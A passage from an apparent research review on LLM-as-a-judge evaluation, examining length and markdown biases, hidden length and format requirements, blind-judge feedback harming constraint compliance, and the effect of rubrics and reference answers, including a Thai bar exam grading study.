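An invented example shows how large this adjustment can be. Suppose a terse model has a model term of 0.3 and a length coefficient of 1.5, and the instruction term for one question is −0.1. The model writes 45 words, the baseline writes 245, and the standard deviation of the length differences is 200 words. The length term is then $1.5 \times \tanh(-1) = -1.14$, and the predicted chance of a win is $\text{logistic}(0.3 - 1.14 - 0.1) = 0.28$. The correction removes the length term, which raises the chance to $\text{logistic}(0.3 - 0.1) = 0.55$.

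On the real leaderboard, the correction made the prompt trick much less effective. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the statistical evidence for this small gain is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

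The correction also created a loophole. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the correction raised their win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

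### The correction under a hidden length limit

Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their method's assumption that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. That comparison is wrong when there is a hidden length requirement. Suppose the system prompt in the numerical example had set a limit of 50 words. The 45-word answer complies and the 245-word answer doesn't, so the short answer should win outright, but the correction gives it a 55% chance. If the system prompt had instead required at least 200 words, the short answer should lose, but the correction would still give it a 55% chance.

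The regression has no term for what the task required. It removes the average association between length and the judge's verdicts, and its correction changes gradually with length, whereas a limit applies at an exact word count. For two answers of 45 and 55 words from the same two models, the length term is only −0.07, so the correction moves the predicted chance from 0.53 to 0.55, even though the shorter answer meets the 50-word limit and the longer one breaks it.

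Hu and colleagues reported both raw and length-controlled win rates for GPT-4 at different lengths, which allows a similar check on real data.

| Words GPT-4 was to write | Average length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

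If an operator had wanted at most 200 words, only the answers in the first row would have been written to fit that limit. The correction more than doubles their score, but they still rank below the answers of 355, 541 and 708 words. An evaluator who trusted the corrected scores would choose a version that regularly breaks the limit.

A model that reliably obeys a short limit also creates a statistical problem. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate how length affects that model's chance of winning, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model never exceeds 50 words, the regression has to extrapolate to longer answers. It may then attribute to the model some losses that the judge's preference for length caused, and the penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ makes this more likely.

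Dubois and colleagues note that adding terms to the regression can handle other biases. A term for exceeding the length limit is possible in principle, but calculating it requires knowing the limit, and anyone who knows the limit could count the words instead.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues proposed a different remedy, AdapAlpaca, which controls for length before the judge compares any answers. They used the GPT-4 answers in the table as five sets of reference texts, one for each range of lengths. The judge then compares each test answer with a reference from the same range, so a 150-word answer is no longer matched with a 364-word one.

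To test this, they also asked 25 people who work in the technology industry or research language models to compare answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called "quality enhancement", for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table shows the percentage of the time each kind of answer won.

| Prompt | Humans, ordinary reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
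|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

For concise answers, the length-controlled win rate was 24 points above the human figure, while the raw win rate was only 5 points above it. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. That seems a little unfair, because the length-controlled figure estimates the win rate at equal lengths, while people voted on answers of unequal length. The human votes with matched references are a closer comparison, and the length-controlled figure is off from those by about 6 points for concise answers, 2 for detailed ones and 10 for the quality enhancement prompt. AdapAlpaca still does better, and is off by about 1 point each time.

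However, the people in this study, like the judge, saw only the question and the two answers. They preferred the concise answer 10.8% of the time, which shows that people also prefer the fuller answer when they don't know that the task called for a short one. This result can't show which answer would have suited an operator with a length limit.

Matching lengths can even remove the credit a compliant answer deserves. If a model keeps to a 50-word limit and the ordinary reference doesn't, AdapAlpaca substitutes a shorter reference, and the model gains nothing from following the instruction. Its length ranges are also too wide for a tight limit. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 45-word answer would still be compared with one about three times as long.

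### The size of the effect in current judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length preference in five judges with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, a model had expanded a short answer (64 words on average) into a longer one (178 words on average) without adding any facts, so the expected verdict was a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. A similar score measures the preference for markdown formatting over plain prose.

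| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length scores average 0.18 and the markdown scores 0.53, so the length effect is about a third as large. Soumik writes that the markdown preference is larger for every model, but for Llama the length preference is slightly larger. The sample is also small, and Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers amounts to a net difference of six pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but the longer answer in them was the original, not the padded version.

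On another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time. All five could therefore recognise when more text meant a more complete answer. Completeness was the right standard only because these questions had no length limit.

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the judges are no longer current. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench and found almost no length preference. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that evaluators can worry less about length when they use standard pairwise prompts, but they tested only one such prompt and warn against generalising from it.

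Other recent measurements are hard to reconcile with a figure that low. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their length preference with that of human annotators. Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by 9.9 points more than the humans did, and GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points more. When the humans called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Soumik's tests also found a clear length preference in Llama 3.3 70B, yet Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.0011 for the same model. Their near-zero values may partly reflect how they calculated them, since even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length if fuller answers tend to be better.

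Judges also favour longer answers in specialised settings. In medical judging, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position. In six-turn conversations, the gain was 3 places. Some of this may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be safer or more complete. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, puts the length preference at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for humans, so people share much of the judges' preference.

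Some judges favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths problems, with a correct and an incorrect solution to each. Four of the five were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one. One 8-billion-parameter model was 81% accurate when the correct solution was concise and 56% accurate when it was verbose. *PRIMEAPE* also includes two small judges that favoured length slightly less than humans did. Length still affects judgements, but the size and direction of the effect vary with the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume a standard correction will fit.

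### Telling the judge about length

The MT-Bench template instructs pairwise judges not to let length influence them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all answers to a fixed length before judging. A judge can recognise repetition as unnecessary, but it can't tell whether relevant detail is unnecessary without seeing what the task required. Cutting the answers can also hide a violation, because the first 50 words of a 245-word answer look like an answer that met a 50-word limit.

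None of the studies above compared the same judge with and without an instruction to ignore length. Soumik tested other changes to the judge's prompt, but none reliably reduced the effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Combining reasoning, a rubric and judging in both orders left all five judges with positive scores, from +0.14 to +0.56. The rubric included completeness, which may have made the judges give more weight to whatever the shorter answer lacked.

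Telling the judge the required length gives it the missing information, but there is little direct evidence on how well judges use it. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, adding context that sometimes included a length changed the verdicts, but the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the other details. Models often miss word limits in their own writing, so they may also misjudge the length of the text they are scoring. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target length ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst.

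Designers of instruction-following tests often avoid the problem by having a program count the words. *VerIF* (2025) uses simple rules to check word counts and a language model to judge style and tone. *AGENTIF* (2025) has an additional category for limits that apply to only one part of an answer, such as the introduction. A language model finds that part, and code counts its words.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses both a word count and a judge to evaluate answers. The researchers added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. That answer was also the baseline. A tested answer that exceeded the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a judge compared it with the baseline, but the judge saw only the original instruction, without the limit.

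Counting over-limit answers as losses appears to have changed which model came out ahead. GPT-4o broke the limit 39.0% of the time and won 35.7% of its comparisons overall, while Llama 3 70B broke it only 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. GPT-4o therefore won about 59% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit, and Llama only about 43%. The two models kept to the limit on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the judge would have favoured GPT-4o without the word count.

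Hiding the limit from the judge does little harm in this design, because both answers the judge sees are within the limit. It would do more harm in pointwise judging, where the judge scores one answer at a time. A 45-word answer could pass the word count and still get a low score for depth from a judge whose prompt omits the limit. Pointwise evaluators therefore need to put the limit in the judge's prompt as well as count the words.

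## How judges treat a required format they cannot see

An operator may specify an answer's format or wording as well as its length. A judge that isn't shown the required format can wrongly mark down an answer that follows it or reward one that breaks it.

In the ticket example, a pointwise judge that gives BILLING 2 out of 10 makes the first error, and one that gives the friendly reply 9 makes the second. A judge can avoid the first error and still make the second, because it may infer from BILLING that the task was to sort tickets, but the friendly reply offers no such clue. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that chooses the friendly reply over BILLING makes both errors at once.

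A judge that cannot see the required format may mark a response down for following it, or fail to mark a response down for breaking it. Which error matters more depends on the models being tested. Only the first error can affect a model that always follows the format, making it look less helpful than it is, while the second leaves a model that often breaks the format unpenalised for doing so. When an evaluator compares these two models, both errors favour the one that often breaks the format.

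### The preference for markdown

Many chat models format their answers in markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Some products can't display it. In a text message, for example, the customer would see raw asterisks, so an operator might ask for plain text in the system prompt. A judge that can't see this request has to score the formatting by its own preferences.

LLM judges have favoured visible formatting for some time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven small open models and made 200 pairs for each formatting feature, such as bold text, by removing the feature from answers that had it. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, emojis 87% and a list 76%, counting ties as half. In existing collections of human votes, people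 also favoured bold text and lists, but less strongly, and they didn't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

Models trained on a judge's verdicts can easily pick up these preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preference data without any lists, and it preferred responses with lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, that rate rose to 77.5%. Training on labels from a judge that cannot see the required format could therefore lead a model to use formatting that the operator has forbidden.

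Soumik's markdown scores, which ranged from +0.10 to +0.76, each come from 50 questions. Each question had two answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer can't explain the result.

Markdown might be easier to read, in which case the judges would be right to prefer it. To check, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs, with the order shuffled, and chose the answer they would rather read and use.

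| Who chose | Share of choices for markdown |
|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so for them the choice was close to a coin toss. Four of the judges had a much clearer preference. Llama's preference was stronger than its 73% suggests, because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose plain prose only 3% of the time. The human sample is tiny, though, and one of the two people ran the study. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points either way, which would leave both Gemini models and Claude well above the human figure and Llama only just above it.

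The preference also depends on the topic. On maths and reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o clearly favoured plain prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may actually help readers of technical answers. The human check doesn't rule this out, because its results aren't split by topic.

When the format requirement is hidden, it hardly matters whether the preference is a bias or good sense, because even a real advantage in readability disappears if the customer's screen shows asterisks instead of bold text. Neither study required its answers to follow a particular format, so these figures indicate which answers a judge is likely to favor when it can't see the requirement, but not how often it would reach the wrong verdict.

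Asking the judges to reason step by step weakened the preference, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude.

### When obeying a constraint costs content

A judge may be right to give a compliant answer a low score, because models often write worse answers under a constraint. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small constraints to 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work. The eight constraints included bans on commas, colons, bullet points and the word "the". All seven chat models they tested gave much less thorough answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to avoid commas, its average answer shrank from 685 tokens (words or parts of words) to 297.

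The constraints themselves don't require such a loss. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B explained vaccines in 402 words without constraints, but in only 55 when it had to avoid the word "the". When it first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without "the", it produced 323 words and kept the original structure. Over a set of such tests, two-step answers from Llama and Mistral were more than 90% as long as the unconstrained ones, compared with about half for one-step answers. Qwen's two-step answers were 59% as long.

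Constraints that businesses use in practice have similar effects. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" cut its answers from 448 words to 113, and a pairwise judge rated them 40% less comprehensive. Asking for a professional tone lowered comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. An operator would normally put both instructions in a system prompt.

#### Pairwise and pointwise results

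The size of the loss depended heavily on how the judge scored the answers. When GPT-4o-mini compared Llama's constrained and unconstrained answers side by side, it rated the constrained ones 23.4% less comprehensive. When it scored each answer alone, the drop was 3.5%. For the ban on bullet points, the drop was 12.9% in side-by-side comparisons and zero when the judge scored each answer alone.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that a pointwise judge misses most of the loss because it has no fuller answer to compare against. This is plausible, since a short answer can be accurate and clear in every sentence. But their two judge prompts differed in other ways:

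- **Formatting.** The pointwise prompt told the judge to assess quality "independent of any formatting constraints the user may have imposed" and to ignore formatting. The pairwise prompt said neither.
- **What the judge rated.** The pointwise score combined informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness. An answer can lose half its content and remain clear. The pairwise judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness.
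- **Use of the scale.** Only the pairwise prompt told the judge to be discriminating and use the full scale.

The instruction to ignore formatting shouldn't stop a judge from noticing missing content, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The different ratings and scoring advice might explain more of it. The experiment shows that a team can get a reassuring pointwise score for answers that a pairwise judge finds much thinner, but it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing one answer rather than two.

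The study also can't show what happens when a judge doesn't know the constraint, because the judge may have seen it. Both judge prompts have a slot for the user's question but none for a constraint. The researchers had attached each constraint to the end of the question, but the paper doesn't specify whether the text in the judge's slot included it.

GPT-4o-mini preferred Llama's unconstrained answer in 97.5% of pairwise comparisons. If it could see the constraint, it was regularly choosing answers that ignored the user's instruction; otherwise, it was sensibly choosing the fuller answer to an ordinary question. Neither prompt included meeting the constraint as a criterion, so obeying it earned no credit.

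#### Checks for lost content

A judge biased toward long, formatted answers would also rate the constrained answers lower, even if they had lost nothing important. The researchers used two checks to rule this out. In the first, ten people with scientific or technical training rated the same kinds of pairs. In the second, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in an unconstrained answer and then looked for each one in the constrained answer, accepting paraphrases. Because GPT-4o doesn't choose the better answer in the second check, a bias toward length or markdown has less influence on the result.

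| Model | Change in comprehensiveness, judge | Change in comprehensiveness, people | Original claims kept | Original length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −14.2% | −17.4% | 53.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23.4% | −27.0% | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −39.9% | −46.9% | 38.2% | 26.9% |

The human ratings support the judge's verdict that the answers got thinner. Like the people who compared answers for Hu and colleagues, these raters didn't know about any constraint, so we can't tell from their ratings which answer suited someone who needed the constraint. Ratings for content fell further (16–44%) than those for conciseness and readability (7–29%), which suggests that the raters weren't only reacting to appearance. Still, they rated the shorter answers as less concise, so a poor overall impression may have affected every rating. The instructions encouraged the low conciseness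 ratings to some extent by warning that a short answer with little content isn't concise.

The claim check is harder to interpret. Two answers to the same question can both be good and still make different points, and the researchers don't report how many claims a second unconstrained answer would share with the first. Their results suggest it could be fairly low. When Mistral had to avoid lists, its answers stayed the same length and GPT-4o-mini rated them slightly more comprehensive, yet they kept only 59% of the original claims. The averages for Mistral and Llama aren't far below 59%, so much of their apparent loss may be a change of content, but Qwen's 38% is stronger evidence of a real loss.

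A low score for a constrained answer can therefore combine a fair criticism with an unfair one. It is fair to mark Qwen down for explaining vaccines in 55 words when it could have written 323 under the same constraint, but not for leaving out the word "the". Comparing the answer with a full one that obeys the same constraint, rather than with an unconstrained one, would separate the two criticisms.

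### Revising answers on a judge's advice

The most direct evidence on hidden formats comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested what happens when a language model revises its work in response to criticism from another model that doesn't know the requirements. They used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format, letter case or keyword. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of their 1,664 constraints before revision.

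Each round had three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, read a response and reported any faults it found.
2. The model that wrote the response revised it using the report. This model still had the full instruction. If the judge reported no faults, the response stayed as it was.
3. IFEval's program checked every constraint again.

The result is convincing because a program scored the revisions in the third step. A second judge might have shared the first judge's mistakes and counted a broken format as an improvement.

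The experiment compared five kinds of report. In the main run, the blind judge saw only the response and none of the instruction.

| What the revising model received | Constraints met afterwards | Constraints newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Report from the blind judge | 70% | 331 |
| Report from an informed judge, which saw the full instruction | 88% | 64 |
| Report from an informed judge that could only name types of constraint | 85% | 78 |
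| The checking program's list of failed constraints | 90% | 13 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 56 |

The last row, the control, shows that the models could improve their responses a little just by rereading their instructions. With the blind judge's reports, they fixed about as many constraints as they did without any report (90 and 98) but broke six times as many.

An unplanned analysis traced 185 of the 331 broken constraints to the first of the two errors. The judge had reported a fault in text that obeyed the format, and the model then "corrected" it. The models broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't mentioned, while changing something else. In the ticket example, a blind judge would complain that BILLING offers no help with the refund, and the sorting model might respond by adding a paragraph that stops the company's program.

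A separate test on the same responses measured how often the judge missed a broken constraint, which is closer to the second error. The judge found 37.5% of the violations when it had a list of possible constraint types but not the instruction, and 77.9% when it had the instruction.

#### Hiding only the constraints

The blind judge in the main run saw less than a deployed judge, which usually sees at least the user's message. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a more realistic test on 300 of the responses. Another model rewrote each instruction to remove every requirement on format, length, letter case, keywords and structure. The judge saw the remaining request and the response, as if the missing requirements were in a system prompt it could not see.

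After one round of revision using the judge's report, the share of constraints met fell by 8.0 percentage points, with an interval from 4.1 to 11.9. The models broke 66 constraints and fixed 28. Two repeat runs gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. When the models were simply told to revise the same responses, without a report, the share rose by 5.9 points, so the judge's advice made the result 13.9 points worse.

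Kumar and colleagues describe this as nearly the same damage as hiding the whole instruction. On these 300 responses, the fully blind judge caused a loss of 12.0 points, so seeing the request may have prevented about a third of that loss. The interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 7.9 points, so the benefit could be close to nothing. Knowing the user's request helps a judge decide whether a response is on topic, but not whether it should be in capital letters.

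The researchers added this exploratory test after the experiments for which they had written down predictions. It used one dataset and one judge, and a language model wrote the shortened requests. The revising models were fairly small. A stronger model might notice that a complaint contradicts its instructions and ignore it, so the result depends on both how bad the advice is and how readily the model accepts it. This is still the closest test of the situation in the ticket example, and the repeat runs make a chance result unlikely.

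#### More rounds and partial information

Each round of feedback from the fully blind judge made the responses worse. On the same 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%, with most of the drop in the first round. Feedback from the informed judge raised the share to about 92.6% after three rounds, compared with 89.9% for models that were only told to revise.

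Giving the judge part of the instruction removed the harm. With no constraints, the judge caused a loss of 12.0 points. With a random selection that covered 63% of the constraints, it produced a gain of 4.2 points, and with the full instruction a gain of 4.8. This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that an incomplete record can make judges worse. One possible reason is that a judge with a list of constraints checks the list instead of inventing faults.

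The 63% figure needs some caution because the responses in the main run had only about 1.5 constraints each. Many had just one, which the judge either saw or didn't. The partial version also presented the constraints in a different form from the full instruction. The result is encouraging for incomplete specifications, but it doesn't show that a judge can do without a third of a long system prompt.

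Limiting how much the model acted on the report helped less. When the model responded only to the blind judge's most serious complaint, it lost 3.8 points, compared with 10.1 in the same run when it responded to every complaint. Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the written report with a bare score from 1 to 5, which can show the model that something is wrong but not what to change. The model gained 3.6 points, less than the 5.9 it gained with no report at all.

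Even a judge that sees the instruction often misjudges whether a response follows it. In one run, the informed judge reported faults on 55% of the constraints that the responses already met. Asking it whether the response satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, lowered the rate to 41% but didn't improve the revised responses. These mistakes may explain why the informed judge had no clear advantage over the control after one round.

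#### A second judge and other tasks

In another exploratory test, Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5. They also ran the experiment on questions from HaluEval and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table shows the change in percentage points after one round, with 300 items per dataset. The blind judge lacked the whole instruction on IFEval, the source material on HaluEval and the problem itself on GSM8K.

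| Dataset | No report | Gemini, blind | Gemini, informed | Haiku, blind | Haiku, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.9 | −12.0 | +4.8 | −9.2 | +7.1 |
| HaluEval | −3.0 | −3.7 | +1.3 | −7.3 | +15.7 |
| GSM8K | −19.3 | −3.7 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 |

Both blind judges led to losses on all three datasets, though the losses on GSM8K were small enough to be due to chance. Giving the judges the missing material helped less consistently. Haiku then led to gains on every dataset, while Gemini led to clear gains only on IFEval. Two more runs with Haiku showed the same pattern of losses and gains.

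The other two datasets also weaken the claim that a blind judge is worse than no feedback. On HaluEval, Gemini's blind reports did about as much harm as a plain instruction to revise. On GSM8K, the plain instruction was by far the worst option and led the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a format by rereading its instructions, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so asking it to revise only makes it doubt a correct answer. If they are right, blind feedback does the most harm when the model could have checked the requirement itself, as it usually can with a format.

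### Checking format separately

When an operator can define a format exactly, a program can check it without evaluating the content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this with character counts and pattern matching. They found that 99% of Llama's answers complied with the comma ban but only 66% complied with the colon ban, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". An evaluator needs both this check and a comprehensiveness rating, because the rating would never reveal the colon violations and the program can't detect that the comma-free answers had lost content.

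The ticket sorter can be evaluated without a judge. One check tests whether the output is exactly BILLING, TECHNICAL or OTHER, and another compares it with the correct label. A company that answers customers by text message would need a judge for the content, but a program could first check the original replies for markdown, then remove the markup from all of them before the judge compares them. Soumik recommends this kind of clean-up to stop judges rewarding formatting. The check has to come first because the clean-up would erase the evidence that a reply broke the rules.

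Tasks that require structured data need a more detailed check. In *HYVE* (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a system for analysing network data, some tasks require answers in JSON, a text format with named fields. The judge, GPT-4.1, receives a schema that defines the permitted fields. It first checks that the output is valid JSON and fits the schema, then compares each field with the correct answer. Text fields must match exactly, but explanations may use different words. Output that breaks the schema can score at most 2 out of 5, however good its content.

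This cap prevents a judge from giving a high score to a detailed answer that the next program can't read. But a single score hides the reason for a failure, since a 2 could mean correct values in broken JSON or wrong values in valid JSON. Reporting format and content separately would be more informative. Ordinary software can also check JSON against a schema, so there is little reason to leave that step to a language model. For short answers, Tan and colleagues use a program that looks for an exact match but ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces. That rule might still be too loose for the ticket sorter, because it would accept "billing" when the company's program may recognise only BILLING.

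Programs can also enforce a format that the task never required. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity tests and found that the rule for extracting a model's answer from its output could change a score by up to 79.7 percentage points, although the typical effect was 1.3. In one test, the software cut off a model's output at the first line break, before the model had given its answer. Fixing this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

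None of the eight tests was meant to measure whether a model follows a format, so Berriche and colleagues used a language model to recognise a correct answer in any form. That is a sensible fix for a test of cybersecurity knowledge, but it would be a mistake for the ticket sorter. The friendly reply mentions "our billing team", so a lenient grader could extract the right label and mark the reply correct, even though the company's program would stop with an error.

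## What changes when the rubric or the reference answer is left out

A program can check whether an output is exactly BILLING, but it takes a judge to assess whether an email to an angry customer is considerate or a legal essay is convincing. Evaluators usually give the judge a rubric, a reference answer or both to specify what to look for. Several studies have removed one or both to see how much worse the judge does.

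### What each one tells the judge

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a template with room for both. After some general directions, it has four slots:

1. the instruction that the model received
2. the response to score
3. a reference answer, labelled as an example of a 5
4. a rubric, which names the quality to judge and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5

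A rubric for the ticket sorter might give full marks only when the output is the correct label and nothing else. That rule applies to any output, even one the evaluator didn't anticipate, but the judge still has to decide which label fits the message. A reference answer of BILLING gives the judge the correct label but doesn't establish whether a longer output would also be acceptable. To check the friendly reply, the judge would need the source material, which neither a rubric nor a reference answer can replace.

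### Removing the rubric, the reference or both

Yamauchi and colleagues tested two judges on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, such as instruction following, reasoning and tool use. People wrote its criteria by hand, often for a single test item. Each judge scored every response five times, and the researchers correlated the average with human scores. They also measured agreement among the five scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring.

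| In the judge's prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, agreement with itself | Llama 3.1 70B, correlation with people | Llama 3.1 70B, agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference for both judges. GPT-4o lost 0.028 without the reference and 0.075 without the criteria, but 0.179 without either, which is more than the two separate losses combined. Each seems to make up for part of the other's absence, since a judge can infer some of the criteria from a good example and some of what a good answer contains from the criteria. A team that tested the two removals separately could conclude that neither matters much, drop both, and end up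 with a much worse judge.

The rubric didn't have to be long. Describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five.

The human raters presumably used the same criteria, so part of the gain may come from the judge learning their scoring conventions. The gain is just as useful if the criteria define what the task required, because a judge without them scores responses against different requirements.

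#### Stable scores from an insufficient prompt

GPT-4o's correlation with people fell by more than a quarter, but its agreement with itself hardly changed. Running the judge several times to check its reliability would therefore not have revealed the problem. Without criteria or a reference, the judge applies a default standard that varies little between runs. Averaging doesn't fix this. When GPT-4o had neither aid, the average of five scores gave a correlation of 0.487, compared with 0.466 for a single score produced without random sampling.

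The stability did depend partly on the judge writing out its reasoning. When GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the rubric and the reference answer lowered its agreement with itself from 0.912 to 0.833, and its correlation with human scores from 0.664 to 0.422. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that when 12 judges rated single responses without a reference, their scores varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, probably because most responses look good on their own.

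So unstable scores are a reason to worry, but stability doesn't show that scores are sound. In another example, from Norman and colleagues, two judges in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affected their verdicts.

### Grading the Thai bar exam

Comparing different judges is a somewhat better check than rerunning the same one, because different models may fill a gap in the prompt in different ways. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) compared judges on a mock Thai bar exam in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three qualified examiners and a panel of language models graded the same 15 essay answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer.

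The regulation is a rubric that combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. A judge who hasn't seen it could hardly guess that a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2–4 points out of 10, while a right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1. The model answer gives the correct conclusion and names the sections of law that decide the case.

The main panel consisted of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. With everything in the prompt, Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges was 0.77. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points without the regulation, and removing the model answer changed one score by 3.5 points.

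Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to judges having to work out the law themselves when they have no model answer. The three judges weren't equally good at this. When the same models took the exam, an examiner who didn't know the answers were machine-written gave them 6, 9 and 2 out of 10 on the first question. Without a model answer, they were probably grading the essays against quite different accounts of the law.

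These figures come from only five candidates answering three questions. The 95% interval for the 0.77 is 0.54 to 0.91, so the size of each drop is uncertain. The test also measured agreement among the judges, not whether their scores moved away from the examiners'.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The three human examiners had an alpha of 0.36, lower than the LLM judges' figure even when the judges had no model answer. Alpha measures how much graders agree, so the judges' higher figure doesn't show that they grade Thai law more accurately than the examiners who wrote the questions.

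The low figure comes from a gap in the regulation. Three essays reached the right conclusion on a question of company law but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. The regulation doesn't specify whether the omission makes the reasoning unusable or merely incomplete. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Leaving out the three essays raises the examiners' alpha to 0.73, close to the judges' 0.79.

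On the same three essays, the main panel gave scores between 5.5 and 7. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 models, and 22 of them gave average scores of 5 or more, close to the scores of the two lenient examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, on two of the three essays. The judges agreed because nearly all of them settled an open question in the same way. If the Bar Council had meant the strict reading, the judges would have agreed just as closely, but their scores would have been wrong.

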